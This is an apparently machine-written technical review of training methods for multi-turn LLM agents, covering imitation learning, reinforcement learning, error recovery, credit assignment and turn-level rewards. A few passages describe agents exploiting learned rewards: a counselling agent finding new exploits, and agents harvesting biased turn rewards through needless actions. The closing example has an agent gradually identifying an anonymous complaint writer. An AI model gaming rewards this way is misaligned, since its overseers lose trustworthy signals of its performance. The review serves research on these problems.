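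This is close to ε_L in the classical theory, the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and DAgger lowered it by about 20% compared with supervised fine-tuning. That doesn't show that covariate shift caused the rise during fine-tuning, because the student trained on the same 684 attempts three times and may have overfitted. Measuring the divergence on new histories written by the teacher would help to separate the two explanations. If it rose only on the student's histories, covariate shift would be the more likely cause.

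The average also combines early and late turns, so it doesn't show whether DAgger lowered the student's disagreement with the teacher equally on every turn or mainly late in the task, where errors caused by earlier errors should appear. Only a mainly late reduction would show that training on mixed histories slows the growth of error within a task.

### When the teacher works differently

A teacher that succeeds on its own trajectories may still give poor guidance on the student's. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, using a crafting game where an agent combines ingredients over several turns to make a target item. They trained small models from scratch to control which recipes each model knew and how many bad demonstrations it had seen.

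On-policy distillation worked well even on long tasks when the teacher was suitable. The next table shows one student's success rate, averaged across tests of all lengths, for each task length used in further training. The student's earlier training had included twice as many bad ways of playing as good ones, and its average success rate before the further training was 15.2%.

| Length of training tasks | On-policy distillation | GRPO |
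|---|---|---|
| 1–5 steps | 33.6% | 22.6% |
| 6–8 steps | 34.1% | 14.9% |
| 9 or more steps | 33.8% | 13.6% |

GRPO learns from differences in score between attempts at the same task, so it gets no training signal when every attempt fails. This student had never succeeded on the longest test tasks. Distillation still worked because the teacher could give feedback on every token of a failed attempt.

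For a student with equal numbers of good and bad examples, distillation again gave a higher average success rate than GRPO. But copying one teacher also made the student's attempts less varied, and it solved 46–48% of tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 53–55% after GRPO.

The results depended on whether the teacher used the same recipes as the student, even when both teachers compared had perfect scores. On tasks of 6–8 steps in the training domain, the student's success rate rose from 13% to 42% with the matching teacher and fell to 6% with the other. Averaged over all domains and task lengths, its success rate still rose with the mismatched teacher, from 26% to 31.5%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 44% to 37%. Men and colleagues think the student first picked up the teacher's general way of planning, then began to lose its own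 recipes without properly learning the new ones.

The mismatched teacher was competent, but it gave low probabilities to steps that were correct under the student's recipes. Similarly, an engineer and a stronger coding model may prefer different valid repairs. A developer therefore needs to know both how often a teacher succeeds and whether its corrections help the student from the student's current state.

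One way to reduce the mismatch is to use the same model as both teacher and student, and give the teacher extra information. *Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with hints written by people. The agent, based on Llama-3.1-70B, first learned to act without the general instructions and tool descriptions in its prompt. It then attempted the training tasks alone. People looked for recurring mistakes, such as failing to print a value before using it, and wrote a short hint for each. Another model found the turns where each mistake occurred. Given the hint at those turns, the agent wrote better actions, and it was then trained to act that way without the hint.

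Two rounds of correction raised success from 91.8% to 97.9% on ToolQA, a set of questions that require looking things up with tools, and from 82.8% to 90.3% on OfficeBench, a set of office tasks. This took only 32 hints for ToolQA and 24 for OfficeBench, because one hint could correct the same mistake in many places. The trained agent slightly outperformed its first teacher, the original model with hints chosen for each task in its prompt, which scored 96.9% and 89.1%. However, Alakuijala and colleagues wrote the hints themselves, and they expect the amount of human work to grow with the number and complexity of tasks.

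### Better recovery without better moves

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher, and it trains the agent on long stretches of its own behaviour. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* tested what the agent learns from this in two settings where a program can score individual actions. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid, and the program calculates the exact value of each move, assuming the best possible play afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits code on each turn and sees which tests the code fails. Each submission's score is the share of tests it passes.

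Half of the histories came from a 4-billion-parameter model before GRPO training, and half came from the same model afterward. Both versions then chose 16 actions given each history. The trained version's actions were better on average in only 42.8% of FrozenLake histories and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT histories.

The result reversed when the researchers deliberately introduced an error. In FrozenLake, they inserted a random move that took the agent further from its goal. In DeepCoder-MT, a smaller model damaged the agent's program so that it passed fewer tests. The trained version then made the better choice in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in DeepCoder-MT. When each version continued to the end, the trained one succeeded 51.3% of the time in FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the untrained one, and 38.5% of the time in DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%.

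A third test used real mistakes from the tool-use benchmark BFCL. Both versions received 191 histories that ended in a failed tool call and had one turn to respond to each. The trained version corrected the call 41.4% of the time and the untrained one 27.2%.

The pattern developed gradually during training. On DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097. The second figure could exaggerate the decline because it was measured on a fixed set of histories from the untrained model, which the trained agent may rarely reach. A lower score on one submission may also be reasonable if the agent submits a rough program early to see which tests fail. This second explanation fits FrozenLake less well, because each move there was scored by its long-term value and quality still tended to fall.

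Training can raise an agent's success rate even if the agent makes more mistakes, provided it repairs enough of them. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 10% of turns and fails to repair half of them, so each turn has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake. If training raises the mistake rate to 12% but lowers the share left unrepaired to 30%, the chance of a fatal mistake falls to 3.6% per turn. Over ten turns, the success rate rises from 60% to 69%. But if a task allows only three turns and leaves no time for repairs, the success rate falls from 73% to 68%.

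The results were much the same when the researchers limited the number of turns. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each version solved at least once in eight attempts.

| Task | Untrained, quarter of the turns | Trained, quarter of the turns | Untrained, all turns | Trained, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3 | 28.7 | 61.6 | 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0 | 29.2 | 48.3 | 59.0 |
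| BFCL | 3.0 | 2.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

### How far this is about recoverability

These experiments suggest that reinforcement learning helps an agent recover from its own mistakes. Training doesn't change recoverability, μ, because μ assumes that an expert takes over after the mistake, but it can change how much of the possible recovery the agent achieves without an expert.

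The tests also don't measure how much an error lowers each version's success rate. That would require letting both versions continue from the same histories without the inserted error. Suppose that, without the error, the trained version would have succeeded in 64% of those FrozenLake attempts and the untrained one in 51%. The error would then have lowered both success rates by about 13 percentage points, and the trained version would simply be better at finishing the game. The better choices after an error are evidence against this explanation, but they don't rule it out.

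The settings also make mistakes easy to correct. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent can submit a complete new program every turn, so an expert could repair any mistake on the next turn. A database agent that deletes the only copy of a table can't recover it later. The researchers discuss irreversible actions like this but didn't test them, and they describe the errors they inserted as proxies for real ones.

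The most relevant evidence on whether errors grow is how action quality changed over a trajectory. The trained agent started slightly worse than the untrained one and overtook it later. If an untrained agent does worse as its history fills with mistakes, training on its own trajectories seems to counter some of that. However, the comparison pools histories from different attempts, and only unfinished attempts contribute to the late turns. Measuring the hazard on the same tasks at several lengths, before and after training, would be more convincing.

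### Turn rewards in a game and in tool use

*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* also tested whether rewarding single actions directly stops them from getting worse. In FrozenLake, rewarding each move by its exact value made performance much steadier across turn limits, especially at the tightest ones.

BFCL has no exact values, so the researchers tried substitutes. GiGPO compares actions taken from the same state in different attempts, while PPO trains a second network to predict how well the rest of the task will go. In FrozenLake, both methods raised the share of tasks solved with a quarter of the turns from 28.7% under GRPO to about 38%. In BFCL, where GRPO reached 2.5%, they reached only 3.4% and 4.2%. The researchers also had GPT-5.6 Sol score each action from 0 to 10, but report that even this strong judge didn't provide consistently good turn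 rewards.

This is a useful warning about available turn rewards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reward errors because FrozenLake and BFCL differ in many ways besides the accuracy of their rewards. For example, many attempts in a small grid pass through the same square, as GiGPO requires. A cleaner experiment would keep FrozenLake and add known errors to its exact values.

Varying the turn limit during training helped in all four tasks without any rewards for individual turns. For each task, the method draws a limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns and tells the agent what it is. With a quarter of the usual turns, the share of tasks solved was about 9 percentage points higher than with ordinary GRPO in both FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT. Results with all the turns were also slightly better, and the quality of single actions no longer fell. An outcome reward can therefore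 teach better individual actions when the agent has fewer chances to make up for bad ones.

### How often agents repair their mistakes

The inserted errors show how agents respond to mistakes, but not how often agents make and repair them in ordinary use. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) estimated this for Qwen3-8B on BFCL and on τ²-Bench's customer-service conversations. They had GPT-5.6 Terra mark every clear error and decide whether a later step corrected it.

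| | BFCL | τ²-Bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Errors later corrected | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Trajectories with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Of those, trajectories with every error corrected | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

Most errors therefore remained uncorrected, but many of them can't have caused the agent to fail. By these figures, only about 7% of τ²-Bench trajectories had no uncorrected error, yet the same model scored 33.6% on that benchmark. Even if all of the 7% succeeded, roughly a quarter of attempts must have succeeded despite an uncorrected error, or the judge marked some harmless steps as errors. The judge also had instructions to count corrections conservatively. The recovery rate is therefore a poor estimate of the share of mistakes that don't cause the agent to fail.

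Li and Cai then trained the agent specifically to recover from errors. They look for points where attempts at the same task diverged and ended differently, or where the agent repeated itself. Another model writes a hint, and the agent restarts from that point with the hint in view. They credit the new actions according to how much better the second attempt ended than the first. During training, they remove the hint from the history so that the agent learns to notice the problem itself.

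In one example, an agent had to set a spending limit worth 20,000 renminbi. It correctly converted this to 2,857 US dollars but set the limit to 20,000 dollars. On the next turn, it noticed the mistake and entered the right figure.

Ordinary reinforcement learning with Reinforce++ reduced the number of errors but hardly changed the recovery rate. ReflectPO reduced errors further and corrected 2.5 percentage points more of them than Reinforce++ did, a small improvement on a base rate of 19%. The overall benchmark score rose more, from 41.3 with Reinforce++ to 45.4 with ReflectPO. Nearly half of that gain came from a better way of assigning credit to actions in the original attempts, which raised the score to 43.2 without any recovery training.

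The Reinforce++ result may not conflict with the finding that GRPO mainly improves recovery, because the two were measured differently. Li and Cai counted corrections in the situations each agent reached, while the earlier tests gave both versions the same history. An agent that makes fewer easy mistakes may be left with harder ones, so its recovery rate can stay the same even if it has become better at recovering.

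Recovery is also hard to learn from examples because successful ones are rare. In the crafting game, Men and colleagues found very few trajectories that succeeded despite a wrong step. They recommend adding histories that already contain errors to the training data, since perfect demonstrations don't teach recovery.

### What new trajectories cannot correct

DAgger's guarantee compares the student with its teacher, so it doesn't cover the teacher's own mistakes. In the coding experiment, the teacher fixed only about 29% of the training bugs. Supervised fine-tuning used only those successful attempts, whereas DAgger kept any attempt with a valid patch, even if the patch was wrong. The DAgger student therefore trained on many answers from a teacher that was failing. The teacher may also be less reliable on the student's histories than on its own, since a history full of errors could cause the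 self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

How much work the labelling takes depends mainly on who the teacher is. If an attempt lasts about 40 turns, five rounds of 512 attempts require roughly 100,000 teacher answers. That is practical for a model, which does about as much work to label a turn as to demonstrate one, so in this case Li and Zhang's comparison favours interactive imitation over behaviour cloning. Human experts have to read a long history before answering, which could make this many answers impractical.

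Irreversible actions limit both approaches. If the student deletes a database, the teacher can provide the correct action for that turn, and training on it may prevent the same mistake in future. But the turns that follow provide no useful training data. Collecting the data also requires running the student's own actions, so training has to use an environment where a deletion does no lasting harm.

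Training on the agent's own trajectories is limited mainly because it changes which histories a learned reward model scores, but not how it scores them. Suppose that on 50-turn tasks the reward model's error is 0.01 per turn on both the best policy's histories and the trained agent's. On 100-turn tasks, the agent reaches unfamiliar histories where the error is 0.03, while the error on the best policy's histories stays at 0.01. If the agent maximises the total learned reward, its maximum loss then rises from 1 unit to 4. Training the reward model on accurate human labels for the unfamiliar histories might return its error there to 0.01. The maximum loss at 100 turns would then be 2, so error would accumulate in proportion to the number of turns instead of compounding.

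This works only if the new labels are more accurate than the old scores. If the same frozen reward model scores the new histories, the maximum loss stays at 4 units. If the people labeling the histories share the reward model's mistake, for example because they also prefer a confident closing message, more labels won't remove it.

Reinforcement learning can move an agent far from the reward model's original data. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, most of the trained agent's individual actions were plausible under the untrained model. But whole successful trajectories on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, were about 10^99 times as likely under the trained model as under the untrained one, a log-probability difference of about 228. Much of this difference may come from harmless changes in wording, because the calculation includes the agent's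 written reasoning. Still, data collected from the untrained model would almost never contain these exact trajectories.

None of these five studies trained an agent on a learned reward with known errors, so they don't show how often relabelling would help in practice. After Baldo and colleagues retrained their counselling agent's reward model, the agent found mostly new exploits, which is a reason for caution.

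## Does feedback on every turn teach more than one score at the end?

When an agent trains on pass-or-fail results, a 50-turn repair produces a single number. GRPO applies that number equally to every turn, so a failed attempt makes all of its actions less probable, including the good ones. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of this problem, gives the example of a wrong tool call at turn 3 that receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it.

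Feedback on every turn could help, but it takes more work to collect than one final score, and a model that supplies it will sometimes be wrong. A developer may not need it if final scores already contain enough information. Theorists have proved some results that suggest they do and others that suggest they don't.

### Learning turn scores from totals

Jia and colleagues consider a learner with n recorded trajectories, each labelled only with its total reward. From a class F of possible reward functions, the learner picks the one whose turn scores add up most closely to the recorded totals. If F contains the true reward and totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability 1 − δ, for every policy π,

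|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ constant × H^(3/2) × √( C_sa × log(|F|/δ) / n ).

Here C_sa is the state-action concentrability of π relative to the policy that collected the data. If C_sa stays fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 2.8, and the learner needs eight times as many trajectories to keep the bound constant. The number of trajectories needed therefore grows polynomially with the horizon. A developer can use the fitted scores to fill in the missing turn rewards and then run any algorithm that requires them.

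The result is surprising because large errors could cancel within a total. A reward model might overrate the first half of an attempt by 0.3, underrate the second half by 0.3, and still match the recorded total. The proof shows that this cancellation is limited when different attempts pass through the same state. Suppose attempts reach one state at turn 25 by two routes, and nothing afterwards depends on the route. If the reward model overrates only the first route, it can't correct that total by underrating later turns without making the second route's total too low. At any state the data visits often, the errors made before it must therefore be nearly the same for every route. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and they can be at most C_sa times as common under the new policy, a ratio that doesn't multiply from turn to turn.

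This guarantee covers the total score, not the scores for individual turns. The reward model could still score an action 0.3 too high and the next turn's action 0.3 too low. An agent that maximises its total score would be unaffected, but one that maximises each turn's score separately could choose the wrong action.

Coverage is the hardest condition to meet. When the state is the whole history, attempts that differ never reach the same state afterward, so C_sa can grow exponentially with the number of turns. In the earlier example, it rose from 117 at 50 turns to nearly 14,000 at 100. To keep the same bound, the learner then needs about 940 times as many trajectories, compared with eight times as many if C_sa stayed constant. Labeling every turn doesn't solve this, because in the worst case a learner that gets every turn's true reward also needs data in proportion to C_sa. The two kinds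 of feedback remain comparable, but neither guarantee is much use unless the models treat similar histories alike.

Comparisons between whole trajectories are weaker evidence than numerical totals. With comparisons, Jia and colleagues' bound gains a factor of V × e^(2V), where V is the highest possible total reward on the Bradley–Terry scale. If each turn can contribute at most 0.1 to the total reward, the factor is about 110,000 at 50 turns and 4.9 billion at 100. They attribute the exponential to the Bradley–Terry model itself. When two trajectories have very different rewards, raters almost always choose the better one, so their choices provide little information about how much better it is.

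### When the total hides the answer

The data in those results is fixed, but in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study an agent that collects its own data and sees only the total reward of each attempt. Their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov × d × H³/ε² attempts to find a policy within ε of the best, where d measures the complexity of the functions being learned and C_cov measures how well a single dataset could cover every policy at once. This is about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm needs with a reward on every turn.

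The algorithm fits the reward and the value of future states together. Chen and colleagues show that fitting a reward model first and then exploring according to it can fail completely, because errors in the model can keep the agent from collecting the data that would correct them.

They also prove that learning from turn rewards sometimes takes exponentially fewer attempts than learning from totals. In one family of two-turn problems, an existing algorithm learns from turn rewards in about d²/ε² attempts, where d is the number of dimensions in the reward formula. Any algorithm given only totals needs at least on the order of e^(cd) attempts, for some constant c, to get within 0.1 of the best reward with a probability of 3/4.

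Feedback on every turn can teach more than one score at the end, as in a simplified case where an agent has to set d dials. The first turn's reward rises as the dials approach the right setting, and the second turn's reward falls by the same amount unless the dials are almost exactly right. An agent that sees both rewards can follow the first one to the answer. An agent that sees only the total has to search almost blindly, because the total is the same for nearly every setting.

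### How far back a final score reaches

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final scores are needed to tell whether one early step was good. The number depends on η, the share of the evidence about that step that survives each later step.

Suppose a repair agent is either on track or off track. On each turn it has a 5% chance of leaving the track if it is on it, and a 5% chance of getting back if it is off. Each turn then shrinks the difference between having been on and off track to 90% of its size. The evidence depends on the square of that difference, so η is 0.81. To judge turn t with a total error probability of at most e, a learner needs at least

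n ≥ (1 − e)² / (η^(H−t) × Δ²)

final scores, where Δ² measures how much the step changed the agent's situation immediately afterwards. With Δ² = 0.2 and e = 0.1, judging the first turn takes at least 123,000 attempts in a 50-turn task and 4.7 billion in a 100-turn task.

Solving the formula for distance gives the critical horizon, the farthest a turn can be from the end for its quality still to be estimated from n final scores. It is roughly ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η), which is 36 turns for 10,000 attempts in this example. Ten times as many attempts would add only 11 turns.

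An inspection partway through the task leaves fewer turns over which evidence can be lost. If η is the same throughout, evenly spaced inspections are best for the turn that is hardest to judge. A 100-turn task with a critical horizon of 36 needs at least two inspections, for example after turns 33 and 66. Emadi proves that if η varies, placing each inspection as late as the available data allows minimizes the number needed. The inspections are then closer together where evidence fades fastest. In a simulated 20-step process with three inspections, even spacing had 40–47% lower worst-case error than the alternatives.

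### Why these results are compatible

Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues' theorem to coverage, which worsens exponentially as the chain of steps gets longer. This fits an agent whose state is its whole history, but it can't be the full explanation, because the evidence still fades in the on-track example, which has only two states, both common.

The two results also address different problems. Jia and colleagues' theorem is about a policy's total reward, while Emadi's bound is about detecting that a particular turn was wrong, which is much harder. In the example, detecting a mistake on turn 1 is hardly worth the effort. Leaving the track on that turn lowers the chance of being on track after turn 50 by only 0.9^49, or about 0.6 percentage points, because the agent has so many later chances to leave or return. A policy can therefore get that turn wrong and still be nearly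 optimal.

When mistakes are permanent, the final score retains evidence about early turns over longer tasks. If the agent instead has a 2% chance on each turn of making a mistake it can't recover from, η is 0.98, and the critical horizon for 10,000 attempts is about 376 turns. Final scores can therefore still be informative about early turns in tasks where an early mistake does the most harm.

Emadi's bound also accounts only for final scores. A learner that reads the intermediate states can learn which late states lead to success, then judge earlier turns by the states they lead to. PPO's critic, a second network, works this way. Emadi cites evidence that critics trained on long reasoning chains tend to make nearly the same prediction for every early step, and argues that this is the best they can do when little evidence about those steps remains. The critics may instead have failed to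 recognise which histories are equivalent.

Chen and colleagues' exponential gap between feedback on every turn and a single total appears with only two turns, so length doesn't cause it. The gap arises when a simple formula for the reward makes learning easy, but adding up the turn rewards hides that formula. Their algorithm for learning from totals relies on coverage rather than on such a formula, so it doesn't contradict the gap.

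### What a turn's score should measure

Counting correct turns is a poor way to give feedback on every turn when one mistake ruins the task, because an agent can get nearly every turn right and still usually fail. In a small test by Emadi on school mathematics, 8 of the 50 solutions had at least 80% of their steps right but reached the wrong answer.

Jia and colleagues prove that a safe choice is the advantage function of any policy, even a weak one. For a reference policy b, this is

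A_b(s, a) = Q_b(s, a) − V_b(s),

where Q_b is the expected total reward if b takes over just after action a, and V_b is the same quantity if b takes over just before it. By the performance difference lemma, the advantages that a new policy π collects over a trajectory add up, on average, to J(π) − J(b). Since J(b) is fixed, the policy with the highest sum of advantages also has the highest true reward.

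Using Q_b as the turn reward can lead to the wrong policy. Suppose a repair takes two turns. On the first, the agent can either apply a workaround that passes the hidden tests 60% of the time, whatever it does next, or reproduce the bug. After the bug is reproduced, the right edit passes 90% of the time and the wrong edit never passes. The reference policy would apply the workaround, but if it took over after the bug had been reproduced, it would always make the wrong edit.

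| Agent's choices | Q_b, turn 1 | Q_b, turn 2 | Sum of Q_b | A_b, turn 1 | A_b, turn 2 | Sum of A_b | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workaround | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Reproduce, right edit | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 90% |
| Reproduce, wrong edit | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0% |

An agent that maximises the sum of Q_b chooses the workaround, because that sum counts the same 60% chance of success on both turns. The sum of advantages counts only changes in the chance of success, so it ranks the choices correctly. Jia and colleagues prove that the loss from using Q_b can be at least a third of the maximum reward. Their warning applies when Q-values are added up as rewards, but many algorithms use a Q-value only to weight the action it belongs to.

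The advantage is safe only if the agent maximises its sum over all turns. An agent that considered only the first turn would choose the workaround, which scores 0, over reproducing the bug, which scores −0.6. The optimal advantage that Knox and colleagues studied avoids this because it is calculated as if the best possible choices follow.

Errors in an estimated advantage accumulate over turns. If the typical (root-mean-square) error is ε per turn, the loss over H turns is at most 2H × √C × ε plus any shortfall in optimization, where C measures how well the data behind the estimates covers every policy. With C = 4 and ε = 0.001, the first term is 0.2 over 50 turns and 0.4 over 100. Such accuracy is hard to achieve, since measuring a success rate near 50% with a standard error of even 0.01 would take 2,500 continuations from a single history. In practice, developers fit a model to a few continuations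 from each of many histories, which brings back the usual problems of a learned reward.

### Rewards designed for each turn

The simplest turn rewards come from programmed checks. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents*, tested whether the timing of these rewards matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer trivia questions in two turns, a Wikipedia search and then an answer. One agent learned only from the final result. A second also earned rewards for steps such as running a working search and retrieving results that contained the answer, but received everything as one sum at the end. A third received the same rewards on the turns that earned them.

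The third agent's method, MT-GRPO, samples several actions from the same history and compares their immediate rewards. It then adds a discounted share of the credit from later turns and the final result.

| Training | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 4.7% |
| None (instruction-tuned model) | 15.6% |
| Final result only | 0% |
| Turn rewards added to the final result | 33.5% |
| Turn rewards credited to each turn | 50.1% |

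The last two agents had the same rewards, so the 16.6-point gap comes from how the algorithm assigned credit. The agent trained only on the final result stopped making successful searches. This looks more like a failed training run than a general limit of final scores, since agents in other experiments learn well from final scores.

MT-GRPO doesn't scale to long tasks because, with G alternatives per turn, it needs G^(K−1) attempts for a task of K turns. With G = 8, two turns take 8 attempts, five take 4,096 and ten take about 134 million. For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues used PPO, whose critic avoids this branching, and had a language model judge each turn. Per-turn rewards again did better than delayed or final ones on search and game tasks.

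### Turn rewards learned from final results

Other methods need no labels for individual turns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, call theirs iStar. It repeats this cycle:

1. The agent makes several attempts at each task, and a checker or reward model sorts them into better and worse.
2. A second language model trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the preferred attempt relative to the other.
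3. Each action gets a turn reward of β × ln(p_new/p_old), where p_new is its probability under the second model and p_old its probability under the agent that produced it.
4. The agent trains on a combination of the final score and the turn rewards, each standardised within the group of attempts.

With β = 0.05, as in the experiments, an action that the second model makes twice as probable earns a reward of about 0.035. The turn rewards for an attempt add up to β times the log-ratio for the whole trajectory, which is the quantity DPO fits to the comparisons. This resembles Jia and colleagues' method of fitting turn scores to totals and has the same weakness, which is that different ways of dividing credit between turns can fit the comparisons equally well.

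Liu and colleagues added iStar to RLOO, a method similar to GRPO, and success on the shopping task WebShop rose from 77.4% to 86.5%. On VisualSokoban, a puzzle where a badly pushed box can get stuck permanently, success rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. They also tested iStar in SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations, where GPT-4o scored how well the agent met its goals. Scores on the hard scenarios rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when a Llama agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues report these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are 0.14 and 0.48 points on a ten-point scale, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

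Removing parts of the method showed that the form of the credit matters. These figures come from one run each.

| Credit used in training | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Final score and the puzzle's own turn rewards | – | 87.5% |
| Learned turn rewards added to the final score | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Learned rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

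Rewarding each token worked less well than rewarding each turn, which Liu and colleagues attribute to noise. Other evidence also suggests that the turn is a sensible unit. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined a critic's predictions in about 2,000 attempts by a search agent. Differences between turns typically accounted for 89.5% of the variation in those predictions within an attempt. The paper's method estimates credit for each turn, then divides it among the tokens. It beat strong baselines on search, tool-use and automation tasks.

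An agent can also say which turns mattered. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), the agent summarises its history when the context gets too long and cites the turns that supplied important evidence. The software then compares similar turns across attempts at the same question. A cited turn earns the most credit if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It earns no extra credit if both successful and failed attempts cite it, and a turn that appears only in failed attempts can receive a larger penalty. Without this comparison, an agent rewarded for its citations could cite every turn.

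On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, Self-Credit beat the best competing method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. The test set has only 83 questions, so these leads amount to about seven and five questions. Yin and colleagues also report leads of 4.9 points on GAIA and 4.7 points on another research benchmark, which makes a real benefit more likely.

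### If only some of the turns matter

The benefit of turn-level credit should depend on how many turns affect the result. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls a turn routine if every action the agent could take leads to the same distribution of final rewards. For example, once a repair agent has decided to look at the failing tests, the command it uses to display them may hardly matter. All other turns are called critical, and the decision density, ρ, is the share of turns that are critical.

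When training uses only the final score, a routine action becomes more probable after a success and less probable after a failure. These changes average out to zero, but in any one batch they are noise, and each extra routine turn adds more. A perfect critic would remove this noise by giving every routine action an advantage of zero. Pernot and Retault prove that the signal-to-noise ratio is then higher than with final scores by a factor proportional to 1/√ρ.

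Leaving out constants, this factor is about 4.5 if 5 of 100 turns matter and 1.4 if 50 do. Noise falls with the square root of the number of attempts, so matching perfect turn-level credit with final scores would take about 20 times as many attempts in the first case and twice as many in the second. By this account, length is a problem only when it raises the share of routine turns. A task where 10 of 100 turns matter has the same factor as one where 5 of 50 do.

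The formula explained 99.9% of the variation in the measured ratio over a fifty-fold range of densities in an artificial environment where Pernot and Retault could set ρ exactly. The environment was built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, and real agents should benefit less. If an agent almost always takes the same action on routine turns, those turns already add little noise, and real turns are rarely completely routine.

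### When a learned turn reward does more harm than good

Pernot and Retault find that these gains last only while the variance of the critic's error stays below the decision density. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a final score adds one unit of noise variance on every turn. Perfect turn scores leave noise only on the critical turns, which reduces the average to ρ per turn. A critic's random errors add a further v on every turn, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/√(ρ + v) times the ratio with final scores.

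| Critic's error variance, v | 5 of 100 turns matter | 50 of 100 turns matter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

A mediocre critic can still help a little when there are 5 critical turns, but with 50 it adds as much noise as it removes. A worse critic makes training with 50 critical turns less efficient than using the final score alone.

Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because more data doesn't average them away. Suppose a turn reward gives 0.01 too much for a needless search. On a task with 95 routine turns, an agent can collect an extra 0.95 by searching on every one, nearly as much as it would earn for a successful repair. Tasks with few critical turns gain the most from accurate turn rewards, but they also give the agent the most chances to exploit biased ones.

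A biased turn reward can help early in training and hurt later. If success is about 50% likely after some action, the average result of n attempts estimates that chance with a standard error of 0.5/√n. A turn reward with a fixed error of 0.05 is more accurate than the average of 8 attempts, whose standard error is 0.18. The two are equally accurate at 100 attempts, and with more attempts the average is more accurate. An agent rarely sees the same history 100 times, but it uses the same parameters for similar histories, so noise in the final results can average out across them while a turn-reward error that recurs in all of them remains.

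Even an accurate turn reward goes out of date as the agent changes. Ren and colleagues bound the error from using the old policy's advantages to improve a new one. If the probabilities of the agent's actions change by at most α on any turn, and no advantage exceeds 1 in size, the new policy's improvement over H turns falls short of the estimate by at most 2H(H − 1)α². For α = 0.01, this bound is 0.49 over 50 turns and 1.98 over 100. The possible error compounds unless the agent changes less on each turn as tasks get longer, or the developer updates the turn rewards more often.

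How much turn rewards help often seems to depend on their accuracy, since exact rewards helped in FrozenLake but the available substitutes hardly helped in BFCL. A developer could check a turn reward before training on it by sampling a few dozen histories and, for each one, running many continuations after each of two possible actions. The check would measure how often the reward is higher for the action that leads to more successes. The developer would need to repeat it during training, on histories from the current agent.

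## Can a limit on each turn's error limit the misalignment of a whole trajectory?

Developers could also use accurate turn scores to limit how badly a whole task can go. By the performance difference lemma, the whole gap in reward between an expert and the agent is the sum of what each of the agent's actions would cost if the expert took over immediately afterwards, averaged over the agent's own trajectories. If feedback keeps this lost advantage below ε per turn on average, then

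J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ Hε.

With ε = 0.001, an agent on a pass-or-fail task succeeds at most 5 percentage points less often than the expert over 50 turns, and at most 10 points less often over 100. This limit grows in proportion to the number of turns, so the error accumulates but doesn't compound. To keep the limit at 5 points when tasks double from 50 to 100 turns, the developer has to halve ε.

In practice a developer sees only scores, not the true losses. If the scores understate the loss by an average of b per turn, the limit becomes H(ε + b). With a measured loss of 0.001 per turn and an understatement of 0.002 per turn, the gap can reach 15 points over 50 turns.

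The guarantee holds only if the histories come from the agent itself, the scores count everything that follows an action, and the objective is a total that can be divided among turns.

### Cases that test the conditions

Suppose reviewers score a new customer-service agent's replies in conversations that an earlier agent handled. The earlier agent always looked up the order before discussing a refund. The new agent sometimes promises the refund first, and then has to break its promise or pay out money it shouldn't. If its average loss per turn is 0.001 in the old conversations but 0.01 in its own, the reviewers would calculate a limit of 5 points over 50 turns, when the true limit is 50.

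Scores that ignore consequences can be too harsh as well as too generous. Shani and colleagues mention a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake but is part of a strategy that raises the final price. Overly generous scores are more dangerous, because steps that are acceptable one at a time can be harmful together. Suppose an agent answers a manager's questions about an anonymous complaint. It reveals the writer's department at turn 10, their age at turn 25, and how long they have worked there at turn 40, which together identify the writer because only one employee fits all three details.

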